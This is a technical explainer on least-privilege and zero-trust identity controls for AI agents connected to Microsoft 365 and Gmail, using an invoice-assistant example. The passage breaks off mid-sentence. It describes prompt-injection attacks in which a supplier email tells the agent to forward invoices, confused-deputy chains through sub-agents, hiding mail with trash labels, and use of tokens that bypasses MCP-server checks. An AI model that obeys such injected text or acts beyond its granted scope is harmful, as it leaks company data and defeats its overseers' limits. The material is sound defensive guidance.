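# Least-privilege and zero-trust identity controls for AI agents connected to email and cloud-office services

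## What does an AI agent hold when it is connected to your email?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the program can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, opens a file or sends a message. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the program calls tools in a loop until the task is complete. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. That request can trigger a mailbox search, several retrievals and a write to disk.

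Microsoft 365, Gmail and Google Workspace all have programming interfaces through which outside software can read, draft and send mail and open files. An agent reaches them through an integration, the software link between the agent and the service. Identity and access controls determine which programs may use this link, for whom, and to do what. Engineers built most of these controls for people and for programs whose behaviour developers fixed in advance. An agent fits neither description well because the model chooses its actions while it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

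The number of tools for such agents has grown quickly. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a program called an MCP server offer tools to any agent that connects to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions rather than only looking things up.

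### The invoice assistant and its connection

Suppose a company's suppliers send their invoices to one shared accounts-payable mailbox. An agent, the invoice assistant, is assigned to read only that mailbox, match invoices to purchase orders, and draft replies, but never send them. A clerk reads each draft and either sends or discards it.

The connection begins when the clerk clicks "connect" in the assistant's settings. The integration redirects the clerk's browser to the mail provider's own page, where the clerk signs in as usual. This procedure follows OAuth, the standard that lets a user or administrator give an application access to an account without sharing the password.

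Next the provider shows a permission screen that names the application and lists the access it is requesting, such as reading or sending mail. Each item corresponds to a named permission, called a scope. If the clerk accepts, the provider records a grant, which links the application, the account and the scopes. In many companies an administrator makes this decision for everyone. The grant remains after the browser session ends, generally until it expires or someone revokes it.

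The browser then returns to the integration with a one-time code, which the integration exchanges for two credentials, an access token and a refresh token. The integration sends the access token with every request, and that token commonly expires in about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer and lets the integration obtain new access tokens without asking the clerk again. In a sensible design, the program around the language model keeps both tokens and attaches the access token to outgoing requests, so the model never receives either one.

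When an invoice arrives, the program gives the model the text of the email, the assistant's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "create a draft in this mailbox, to this address, with this text". The integration adds the access token and forwards the request to the mail service. The service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scopes cover the operation. If so, it carries out the request.

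That check does not involve the invoices, the purchase orders or the clerk. The assistant therefore holds a standing power to do anything its scopes cover, even when the clerk is away from their desk. If the clerk accepted a scope that covers sending, "never send" is only a sentence in the assistant's instructions, which the mail service does not check.

### What a valid token proves

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether the requester may do what is requested. A valid access token is reasonably good authentication, because it shows that the request comes from the application it was issued to, or at least from someone holding that application's token. The token also provides part of the authorisation, because it carries scopes. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope such as permission to send email does not record the task, the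 recipient, the limits on content, or the person for whom the agent is acting.

The clerk wants a draft reply to one supplier about one invoice, based on one purchase order, but the provider's record contains an application name, an account, a few scopes and an expiry time. A request to draft that reply and a request to draft a letter changing the company's bank details look alike to the mail service, because both come from the same application and use the same scope.

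This gap existed before agents but mattered less. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and chooses permissions to match, and anyone with the code can check why the app needs each one. An agent's privileges have to follow from a task that someone typed, and that task can change a minute later. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in a software project and then to summarise the same issue. Commenting requires write access to one text box, while summarising requires no write access. The invoice assistant is an easy case by comparison because its task stays the same from day to day, so the company can work out its permissions once, which the owner of a general-purpose personal agent cannot do.

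The provider also has less information for checking an agent than for checking a person. Microsoft notes in its security recommendations for AI that agents acquire access tokens for mail, files and other resources on every interaction, usually without the signals a human sign-in supplies, such as a second authentication factor, a managed device or a location. Access policies written for employees may therefore have nothing to evaluate when an agent requests access.

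### Five layers of authority

If the token does not show whether anyone wants an action, something else must, and it helps to know whose wishes count. Surapani and colleagues divide authority into five layers, numbered 0 to 4. The table applies these layers to the invoice assistant.

| Layer | In the invoice example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0. User | The clerk | Source of legitimate authority for the task |
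| 1. Operator | The company that configures the assistant | Chooses tools, issues credentials, may forbid what a user asks for |
| 2. Agent | The invoice assistant | Interprets the task and proposes actions |
| 3. Sub-agent | A helper that looks up purchase orders | Does one part of the work, with less authority than the agent |
| 4. Tool | The mail service and the order database | Carries out requests and returns data |

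Each agent should have less authority than the person or agent that delegates to it. The clerk may send mail, the assistant may only draft it, and the helper that looks up orders should have no access to the mailbox. In practice, a developer may find it simplest to let the helper use the assistant's own token. The helper then has the same authority as the assistant, and the mail service cannot tell the two apart.

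You can also use the layers to test any finished action by trying to trace it back to a person at layer 0. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify what they draw from this industry survey with "if representative".

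Layer 2 needs particular care. The paper treats the model as an unreliable judge of authority, so the model only proposes actions and a separate component decides whether they go through. According to the paper, training models to be better at refusing improper requests reduces the number of bad proposals, but it works only with some probability, and an attacker who fails can try again.

### Why a mailbox is an unusual resource

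A single grant of full mailbox access gives an agent private data, text from strangers, and a way to send that data out. The mailbox holds prices, contracts, bank details, and the names of staff. Anyone who knows its address can send it messages, whereas most company data stores accept input from only a short list of people. An accounts-payable address, for example, appears on every purchase order the company issues. The agent can also send anything in the mailbox to any email address.

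The mail service has two roles at layer 4 of the five layers. The assistant needs permission to use it, and it supplies text that nobody has vetted. The second role matters because a language model receives instructions and data in the same form. The clerk's directions, the company's rules and the body of a supplier's email all reach the model as text, and the model has no hard boundary between text it should follow and text it should only read. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, compare this with an old weakness of computers. Because computers store programs and data in the same memory, an attacker's data can end up running as a program.

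Prompt injection happens when an agent wrongly treats text in something it reads as an instruction and follows it. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line below the invoice telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The attacker only has to send an email, and needs no password or access to the company's systems.

Some instructions in incoming mail are legitimate, so a filter that deleted all of them would be a poor remedy. If a supplier writes "please quote our new reference number in your reply", the assistant should probably do so. The tool descriptions that an MCP server supplies are also outside text, and they have to influence the agent for it to use the tools. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a harmful injection from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Forwarding ten invoices to a stranger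 changes the invoice task in a way that quoting a reference number does not.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

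The compiler had the right to access that file, but the user did not. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who invoked it, and had no way to indicate which one it was relying on for a given action. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its legitimate authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves.

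Hardy also asked when the compiler's code had become wrong. It was correct until the staff added the licence. Similarly, an email integration that does little harm while it can only read may become dangerous when an administrator adds permission to send, even though its code hasn't changed.

Surapani and colleagues describe the modern version, in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an attacker's request to forward data or start a payment. The agent reads it and hands the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The sub-agent calls a tool with a valid credential, and the tool carries out the request. The service at the end of the chain has authenticated its caller correctly but has no way to detect that the request came from an attacker's email.

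Agents make the confused deputy problem harder. Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules, so an engineer could list every place where it wrote a file. An agent's choices depend on the wording of its input and vary from run to run, and the attacker's request is hidden in ordinary correspondence. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler could not have mixed up its two authorities if it had held one capability for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. Surapani and colleagues agree that a strict capability design eliminates the confused deputy, but found that none of the agent frameworks they reviewed enforces one from end to end.

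### Least privilege and zero trust

Most of the practical controls come from two general rules. The first, least privilege, is that a program should hold only the access its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as one of eight design principles, and wrote that it primarily limits the damage from an accident or error. It therefore suits agents well, because they make errors even when nobody is attacking them. Under this rule, the invoice assistant would have access to one mailbox and the purchase orders, and could create drafts but not send email. Microsoft's and Google's actual scopes match that description imperfectly.

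Under zero trust, a service checks every request on its own merits, whatever network or system the request comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request while assuming that an attacker is already on the network. It compares a network's trusted area to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the one security checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever needs protecting.

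Saltzer and Schroeder had already said that every access to every object should be checked, and that any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check should be viewed with suspicion. An access token is such a remembered result. While it lasts, it stands in for a decision the clerk made on a permission screen, perhaps months ago. The NIST account leaves some room for this, since it allows trust established "sometime recently" to cover a particular transaction.

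Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, a product announcement from early 2026, applies three zero-trust principles to AI. *Verify explicitly* means continuously evaluating the identity and behaviour of agents as well as users. *Apply least privilege* means allowing access only to the models, prompts, plugins and data sources the work needs. *Assume breach* means designing systems to withstand prompt injection, poisoned data and intruders moving from one system to the next. Prompt injection is an important addition because the checks that Rose and colleagues would have a service make cover the requester's identity, device, time and location, and the invoice assistant could pass all of them while acting on a sentence from an attacker's email.

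### Too much access, a false caller, a false instruction

The invoice assistant can go wrong in three ways, and a control that stops one may not stop the others.

The assistant may have too much access. The clerk who connected it may have accepted a scope that lets it send mail, or the grant may cover every mailbox in the company. Even without an attack, a mistake by the model can then do harm. Microsoft says agents often accumulate broad permissions across its APIs. Narrowing the grant fixes this and also reduces the damage from every other failure, because the harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent is authorized to do and hardly at all on how cleverly the instruction is worded.

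The application calling the mail service may be an impostor. An attacker can copy the refresh token from the integration's servers, or register an application with a familiar name and persuade an employee to approve it. In both cases, the mail service receives a valid token. A narrow grant limits what the impostor can read but doesn't help detect it. The company also needs better evidence of who is calling and a quick way to revoke the grant.

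The real assistant can also use its own token, within its scopes, to carry out false instructions from a stranger's email. Stronger authentication does not prevent this, because every identity in the chain is correct. Removing the assistant's permission to send email helps a good deal, since it can no longer mail the company's invoices to an outsider by itself. But it can still save an accurate-looking draft that confirms a supplier's "new" bank account, which the clerk may then send.

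## How small can an agent's access to Microsoft 365 or Gmail be made?

In Microsoft 365, a company can let the invoice assistant save drafts without letting it send mail. Permissions alone cannot do this in Gmail, because every scope that allows creating drafts also allows sending. On both services, even the smallest workable grant gives the assistant more access than its job requires.

### Microsoft's mail permissions

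Outside software reaches Microsoft 365 through Microsoft Graph, a single programming interface for mail, files, calendars and the staff directory. Its main mail permissions are either delegated permissions or application permissions. A delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user and do no more than that user may do. An application permission lets it act as itself, without a user present. The table gives the four main mail permissions as Microsoft defines them.

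| Permission | As a delegated permission | As an application permission |
|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadBasic | Read the user's mail, except bodies, previews and attachments | The same, in every mailbox |
| Mail.Read | Read the user's mail in full | Read mail in every mailbox |
| Mail.ReadWrite | Create, read, update and delete the user's mail, but not send | The same, in every mailbox |
| Mail.Send | Send mail as the user | Send mail as any user |

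Mail.Read, approved as an application permission, covers every mailbox in the tenant, the organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud. If an administrator approves it so that an assistant can read invoices, the assistant can also read the chief executive's mail. Mail.Send, approved the same way, lets the assistant write to anyone under any employee's name. Microsoft requires an administrator's approval for the application versions of these permissions but not for the delegated versions.

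Mail.ReadBasic would suit an agent that counts messages or sorts them by sender. The invoice assistant needs more access because amounts and bank details appear in email bodies or attachments. It also needs Mail.ReadWrite to save a draft, since Microsoft offers no drafts-only permission. Mail.ReadWrite also lets it delete a supplier's email or rewrite a draft that the clerk has already checked.

Mail.ReadWrite has let applications change messages after they arrive, so an agent could alter the bank details in a genuine invoice email. From 31 December 2026, an application will need one of the new Mail-Advanced permissions to change the subject, body or recipients of a message that is not a draft, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). Mail.ReadWrite will still allow changes to drafts, so an agent with that permission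 could still alter a reply before it is sent.

Because several people share the accounts-payable mailbox, a delegated permission would give the assistant wider access than an application permission that an administrator has restricted to that mailbox. The delegated permissions in the table cover the signed-in user's own mail. Microsoft has separate versions for mailboxes that colleagues have shared with the user, such as Mail.ReadWrite.Shared, but these also cover the user's own mailbox. If the clerk accepts one, the assistant can read and edit the clerk's personal correspondence and the mail in every other shared mailbox the clerk can use.

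### Restricting an application to one mailbox

Administrators make that restriction in Exchange Online, the mail service within Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes the current method. An administrator writes a rule that selects mailboxes by their properties, such as group membership, then registers the application with Exchange and assigns it a role over those mailboxes. For the invoice assistant, the role would be Application Mail.ReadWrite and the rule would match a single mailbox.

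Limiting an agent to certain mailboxes in Exchange has no effect if the agent already has the same permission through Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of users and applications. Application permissions for mail that administrators approve in Entra ID cover the whole tenant, and grants made in Exchange add to those permissions but don't restrict them. Suppose the company approved Mail.Read in Entra ID last year and now uses Exchange to assign the assistant a Mail.Read role over one mailbox. The assistant can still read every mailbox until someone removes the Entra ID grant.

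Microsoft's test command for these roles leaves out permissions from Entra ID, so it can hide the mistake. It would show the chief executive's mailbox as out of scope even though the assistant could open it. An administrator therefore has to check both the roles and the Entra ID permissions.

Older restrictions can also leave an application with more access than expected. Microsoft (2023) recommended application access policies, which narrow a tenant-wide grant to chosen mailboxes, but warned developers that when several methods of authorisation apply, "the most permissive wins". Microsoft has since replaced these policies with the role-based system, but an application can be subject to both. In one of Microsoft's examples, an application can read every mailbox because a policy lets it read only mailbox A and a role lets it read all the others.

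Changes to these roles take effect after 30 minutes to two hours because Exchange caches an application's permissions. The delay is longer for applications in active use. The test command bypasses the cache, so an administrator who removes a role may see the correct result up to two hours before the assistant loses access.

### Gmail's scopes

A Gmail grant normally covers only the account of the user who approved it, so the company doesn't have to take a separate step to restrict the agent to one mailbox. Within that account, however, Google offers fewer useful ways to allow some operations and not others. The table uses Google's descriptions for developers.

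| Scope | What it permits | Includes sending? | Google's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | View labels and headers, but not message bodies | No | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | No | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Yes | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Send email | Yes | Sensitive |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently at once | Yes | Restricted |
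| Full access | Read, compose, send and permanently delete | Yes | Restricted |

The gmail.compose scope lets an agent send email as well as write drafts, though its name may suggest only drafting. Google describes it as "Manage drafts and send emails", and Nylas, which sells email-integration software, lists it among the scopes that work for sending. The wider scopes also permit sending, so switching scopes does not allow drafting without sending. An integration that uses IMAP or SMTP, the older protocols of desktop mail programs, must use the full-access scope.

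Google reviews applications more strictly when they request sensitive scopes, and most strictly when they request restricted ones. If a developer's application stores restricted data on servers or transmits it, the developer must also go through a security assessment. Most cloud-based agents that read Gmail will require this assessment, because the text of each message has to reach the model. Google also accepts requests for Gmail scopes only from applications with an approved use, such as an email client.

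These categories are a poor guide to what an agent could do with its access. Google's *Restricted Scopes* includes gmail.metadata, which exposes no message text, but omits gmail.send. This ranking makes sense if the main worry is a company harvesting private mail, but sending is probably the greater danger for an agent that strangers can write to. The assessment also doesn't reduce an application's access, so one that has passed it can still send mail under gmail.compose.

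Some agents never go through this review. Google's quick setup for personal use creates credentials that work only for one person's account and need no application verification. An employee can connect an agent to their Gmail this way.

### Domain-wide delegation

Google's counterpart to a tenant-wide application permission is domain-wide delegation, which lets an administrator give an application access to Workspace users' data without asking them. The application often runs under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, and acts as whichever user it needs to. Google warns in *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* that the application then has access to data belonging to all of the organisation's users.

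To set this up, an administrator enters the application's ID and a list of scopes. If the only scope is gmail.readonly, the application can read everyone's mail but cannot send any. Unlike in Exchange, the administrator cannot limit the application to certain mailboxes, such as those in accounts payable. Only a super administrator, the most powerful kind in Workspace, can authorise the delegation, and an organisation can require a second super administrator to approve it.

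The invoice assistant doesn't need domain-wide delegation. If the accounts-payable mailbox has its own Google account, someone can sign in to that account and approve a grant for it alone. A developer might still prefer domain-wide delegation because no user has to click through a permission screen, but the assistant would then have access to the whole company's mail when it needs only one mailbox.

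### Google's Gmail MCP server

Google runs MCP servers for Gmail and other Workspace products, so a company can connect an agent without writing its own tools. The public preview began on 1 May 2026, according to Google's product announcement *New* (2026). An early version of Google's setup guide listed nine Gmail tools, which let an agent search and read threads, add and remove labels, and create drafts, but not send mail.

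In the same guide, however, Google told developers to request both gmail.readonly and gmail.compose. Anyone who followed these instructions to connect an agent approved a scope that permits sending. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* specifies that the drafting tool requires gmail.compose, gmail.modify or full access, all of which permit sending.

Leaving out a sending tool gave some protection, because a model that could act only through those nine tools could not send a message, even if an attacker's email told it to. But the access token still allowed sending. Anyone who obtained it could send mail through Gmail's API directly, bypassing the MCP server. An agent that can run its own code could do the same if it found the token on the machine.

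A provider can also add tools later. Google's current guide lists 30, including ones that send, reply to and forward messages, move them to the trash, and create filters. Google now also asks developers to request gmail.modify and a settings scope for creating filters, so some of the new tools may need fresh approval. But users who connected under the earlier instructions had already approved a scope that covers sending.

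Google's MCP servers now also prompt the user for approval before sensitive actions such as sending email. But the MCP server runs this check, so a request sent straight to Gmail with the same token skips it.

Withholding a permission is a stronger control than leaving out a tool, because the mail service checks permissions on every request, whichever program makes it, while whoever runs the MCP server chooses its tools. On Microsoft 365, for example, Unique's documentation *Outlook Semantic MCP* explains that the company's server requests Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, because users should send mail deliberately, in Outlook. Someone who stole the server's token could read and delete mail, but Microsoft would refuse a request to send it.

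Some tools can also do more than their names suggest. In an earlier tool list, Google's *MCP Reference*, the labelling tools accept Gmail's built-in labels, including those for trash and spam. An agent that may only "label" messages might therefore be able to hide them. That would help an attacker who has sent a false notice of changed bank details to keep the real supplier's complaint out of the inbox.

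Google advises users not to let an agent process emails from unverified sources. An accounts payable department can hardly follow that advice, so it has to assume that hostile text will reach the agent.

### The invoice assistant on each service

On Microsoft 365, the smallest grant that lets the assistant do its whole job is the Application Mail.ReadWrite role in Exchange, limited to the accounts-payable mailbox. The company should also check that the assistant has no mail permission in Entra ID and that nothing grants it permission to send mail.

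On Gmail, the equivalent is gmail.readonly with gmail.compose on the accounts-payable account, but gmail.compose also allows sending. To remove that power, the company can grant only gmail.readonly and show each proposed reply in its own invoice software, where the clerk copies the text to paste into Gmail. This adds a few seconds per invoice, but Gmail then blocks any attempt by the assistant to send.

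| Can the assistant... | Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite on one mailbox | Gmail: readonly and compose | Gmail: readonly alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all mail in accounts payable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Save and change drafts there? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete incoming mail? | Yes | No | No |
| Send mail? | No | Yes | No |
| Read colleagues' mailboxes? | No | No | No |

All three grants still expose everything in the mailbox. With either grant that covers drafts, an injected instruction could also make the assistant change a draft after the clerk has checked it but before the clerk sends it. The clerk should therefore read the final text and send it straight away, rather than approve a batch in the morning and send it in the afternoon.

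The company can reduce the exposure further by using separate credentials for reading and writing. The part of the assistant that contains the model holds a read-only credential, and a small conventional program holds the credential for writing. The model passes this program the message to answer and the text of the reply, and the program creates the draft. Anyone who steals the read-only credential can copy mail but cannot change, delete or send it.

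Separate credentials for reading and writing mail work better on Gmail than on Microsoft 365. Google's gmail.compose scope lets an agent manage drafts and send mail but not read the inbox, so a thief with the writing credential could send mail as the company but could not read its invoices. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission includes reading, so the writing credential exposes the whole mailbox.

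Separate credentials for reading mail and creating drafts do little against false instructions if the model can freely use both. An attacker can send an email that instructs the model to read ten invoices and copy them into a message. The program that creates drafts therefore needs its own rules. It might accept only replies to messages already in the mailbox, and address each reply only to the original sender. This would stop the assistant from writing to an arbitrary outside address, but not from replying to the attacker who sent the email.

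### Limits that scopes cannot express

A clerk may want an agent's help with one disputed invoice from one supplier until Friday, but no ordinary mail scope in Microsoft 365 or Gmail is that narrow. Microsoft builds the names of Graph permissions from a resource, an operation and a constraint, as in User.ReadWrite.All. The resource is a kind of data, such as mail, and the constraint sets how much of the organisation's data the application can reach. This format can't specify a thread, a supplier or a date. Google's main Gmail scopes also cover whole accounts.

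Both providers have narrower permissions for small programs that run inside the mail application. Microsoft's *Understanding Outlook add-in permissions* describes one that covers only the item the user has open. Google has scopes that let an add-on view messages only while it is running or while the user interacts with it. These permissions would suit an assistant that the clerk calls up for one invoice at a time, but not one that works through the mailbox overnight, because they depend on a person being there.

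Microsoft allows finer limits on access to files than to mail. In SharePoint, its service for shared files and internal websites, an administrator can restrict an application to selected sites or even selected items in a list. The company can therefore give the assistant access to only the purchase-order site, but it has no comparable way to limit the assistant to one supplier's emails.

The company can narrow the assistant's access by reorganising its mail. In Exchange, the mailbox is the smallest unit that an administrator can assign to an application. A mail rule could copy new invoices into a separate mailbox used only for them, and the assistant's role could cover only that mailbox. The assistant would then have no access to years of contracts and staff correspondence. Any finer limit has to come from software that checks individual tool calls.

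### Temporary access and combined permissions

Permissions also tend to grow after the first approval. Microsoft's July 2026 advice on least privilege for agents describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading because it is quick and the work seems harmless. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants more access than the agent needs and never revisits the decision.

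Microsoft recommends basing roles on the smallest meaningful piece of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than on teams or departments. It also advises separate roles for reading and writing, and extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes privileges. Microsoft warns against assuming that "the agent will only do X" instead of firmly limiting its access. Relying on "never send" in the invoice assistant's instructions makes this assumption.

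For occasional work, Microsoft recommends time-limited elevation. The agent keeps one identity and a minimal role, receives an additional permission when a task needs it, and loses that permission automatically when the task ends. For example, if the company wants the assistant to send every supplier a balance statement once a year, an administrator could assign it, for one afternoon, the Exchange role for sending from the accounts-payable mailbox.

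Microsoft also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. The Exchange command for assigning a role, as Microsoft documents it, has no setting for an expiry date, so the company would have to schedule the removal itself. Because of the cache, a busy application may keep the role for up to two hours after its removal, so access granted for a ten-minute task could last more than two hours. Google's changes to domain-wide delegation can take up to 24 hours to apply.

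Elevation also gives no protection while it lasts, because an injected instruction can get the assistant to use the extra permission as easily as the real task can. The company could prepare the statements from its own accounts and block the assistant from reading incoming mail until it no longer has the sending role.

Several modest permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk to the person who approves it, but together they let the agent collect information in one system and act on it in another. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse an agent's permissions as a whole.

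An agent's total access can grow quickly when a company connects several of Google's MCP servers. A company that connects all nine servers in Google's setup guide requests 29 different scopes. One of these only lets an agent read the user's Drive files. Another, gmail.compose, lets it send email but not open files. An agent with both scopes can email the contents of any file in the user's Drive to a stranger.

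A single approval can make such combinations easy to miss. In SecureAuth's *Google Workspace*, a setup guide for its agent product, an administrator who trusts one application does so for five Google products at once. By default, Google lets work agents in Workspace request access to all Google data, but an administrator can limit an agent to named scopes or block it.

The invoice assistant needs purchase orders as well as mail. If those orders are in Drive, the quick solution is to let the assistant read the whole Drive. This is dangerous on Gmail, where the assistant may already be able to send mail. A safer solution is to give file access only to a lookup tool, which accepts an order number from the assistant and returns that one order.

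## Should an agent act as itself or as its user?

The invoice assistant should act as itself, under an identity that can access only the accounts-payable mailbox. An agent that helps one employee with their own mail should usually act for that employee, so that it can't read more than they can.

People commonly share their personal and work credentials with agents instead of using either arrangement, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. The mail service then can't distinguish the agent from the employee, and the company can't tell later which of them sent a message. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

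### Three ways to give an agent authority

An agent can act with a user's authority through delegated permissions. In Microsoft's example, Alice consents to an agent that schedules her meetings, and it can then manage her calendar but nobody else's. She is accountable for what it does. If she leaves and the company disables her account, the agent can no longer renew its tokens. This arrangement is convenient for a personal assistant but awkward for a shared process. If the clerk who connected the invoice assistant resigned, invoices would pile up until a colleague reconnected it.

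An agent can also hold its own authority, through application permissions or a role. It can access whatever an administrator has granted, and it keeps working at night, after employees resign, and possibly after everyone has forgotten why it exists. The company has to name someone who is responsible for the agent, because there may be no user behind a given request.

Some agents also have a user account, as a new colleague would. Microsoft's directory represents software as objects called service principals, which Microsoft says can't have a mailbox or OneDrive storage, or take part in Teams chats. An agent with a user account can do all three. It can reach its own mailbox, anything colleagues share with it, and anything shared with its groups.

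| | Borrows the user's authority | Holds its own authority | Has its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it reach? | What the user may reach, within the granted scopes | What an administrator grants | Its own mailbox, and what others share with it |
| Who answers for it? | The user | A named sponsor | A named sponsor |
| What if that person leaves? | Access stops | Access continues, and the company needs a new sponsor | Access continues, and the company needs a new sponsor |
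| What does it suit? | Helping one clerk with their own mail | Processing a shared mailbox overnight | Corresponding under its own address |

The invoice assistant works for a department and runs when the clerk is away, so it should act as itself, with its own permissions. Using the clerk's permissions would also expose the clerk's personal correspondence to it. Exchange assigns single-mailbox roles to service principals, and a Microsoft agent identity is a kind of service principal, so the role recommended earlier should work for it. The company should test this before relying on it.

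Giving the agent its own user account could also work. An administrator would share the accounts-payable mailbox with that account, and a delegated permission would then cover both that mailbox and the agent's own. But the company would pay for another licence and create another address that strangers can write to. That is worthwhile only if suppliers need to correspond with the agent directly.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

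Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Agent identities are created from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a "Sales Assistant Agent" separately for North America, South America and several other teams. Each deployment has its own agent identity, but all share one blueprint, so an administrator can disable every sales assistant at once or remove a permission from all of them.

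The blueprint holds the credentials for all the agent identities made from it, which have none of their own. When an agent needs a token, the blueprint authenticates to Entra and specifies the agent it is acting for. Microsoft prefers a managed identity as the blueprint's credential, because its Azure cloud platform stores and renews it automatically, and advises against using client secrets, which work like passwords, in production. This design gives a company fewer credentials to protect, but a thief who took the blueprint's credential could obtain tokens for every agent made from that blueprint.

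A software vendor can publish one blueprint to many customers, but each agent identity works only in the tenant where it was created. One customer's invoice assistant therefore can't obtain tokens for another customer's mail.

An agent identity can also have a sponsor, a person or group who is accountable for it and whom the company can contact after a security incident. The head of accounts payable would be a sensible sponsor for the invoice assistant. When a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, Microsoft's workflows can notify managers and co-sponsors and transfer the sponsorship automatically. This prevents agents from being left without a sponsor, though the new sponsor may know little about the agent.

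The optional user account belongs to exactly one agent identity, and Entra deletes it if someone deletes that identity. It can't have a password or a passkey, so nobody can sign in to it directly. It has no mailbox until the company assigns it a suitable Microsoft 365 licence. Microsoft says the mailbox is then usually ready within 15 minutes, but can take up to 24 hours.

#### Access policies for agents

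Conditional access is Entra's system for deciding whether to issue a token, based on signals such as location or risk. Agents lack many of the signals that employee policies check, so Entra Agent ID lets administrators write separate policies for them. A policy can cover one agent or every agent made from the same blueprint, and Microsoft supplies a template for blocking agents it rates as high-risk.

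These policies cost extra. According to *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, a company needs either Microsoft 365 E7 or a combination of Agent 365 (Microsoft's product for managing agents) with Entra P1 or Microsoft 365 E3. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) gives a list price of $15 per user per month for Agent 365. Every user who delegates access to an agent needs a licence, so licences for 200 employees with personal assistants would cost $3,000 a month. If an agent has its own access, only the people who own, sponsor or manage it need a licence.

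#### Permissions that agents cannot have

Microsoft refuses to give agents certain powerful Graph permissions, even if an administrator tries to approve them. Microsoft lists these examples:

| Blocked permission | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Managing every application in the tenant |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All | Controlling users, groups, roles and directory settings |
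| User.ReadWrite.All | Full control of every user account |
| Directory.AccessAsUser.All | Using the directory as the signed-in user |

The restriction mainly protects the directory, so a misled agent can still do a lot of damage in a mailbox. None of these examples is a mail permission, and Microsoft says an agent may request Mail.Read for a consenting user. Microsoft also says agents may not have tenant-wide write access, but the invoice assistant doesn't need it.

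Microsoft also bars agents from top administrative roles such as Global Administrator, and says they can hold only lower-privileged roles. But its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. An Exchange administrator can change who has access to which mailboxes, so an agent with that role could undo the single-mailbox limit. The company should not rely on Microsoft's list to decide which roles are safe.

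### The on-behalf-of flow, token by token

When the clerk opens the assistant's web page and asks it to find an old message in the clerk's own mailbox, the assistant should act with the clerk's authority, even if it uses its own for the nightly work. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how to do this with the on-behalf-of flow.

Each token contains signed statements called claims. The audience claim, for example, names the service that should accept the token. Three tokens are involved:

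| Token | How the software obtains it | Audience | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tc, the user's token | The web page requests it when the clerk signs in | The blueprint | The clerk |
| T1, the blueprint's token | The blueprint presents its own credential | Entra's token-exchange service | The blueprint and the child agent |
| The Graph token | The child agent presents Tc and T1 together | Microsoft Graph | The clerk and the child agent |

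The web page first sends Tc to the agent's server. The server can't use Tc to read mail because Tc's audience is the blueprint, not Graph.

The blueprint then requests the token T1 from Entra. It authenticates with its own credential and puts the child agent's ID in the *fmi_path* field. Entra returns T1, which records both the blueprint that requested it and the child agent it is for.

Next the child agent makes a request under its own ID. It presents T1 as proof of who it is and Tc as proof of whom it is acting for, and it names the Graph scope it wants. Entra checks three things before it answers:

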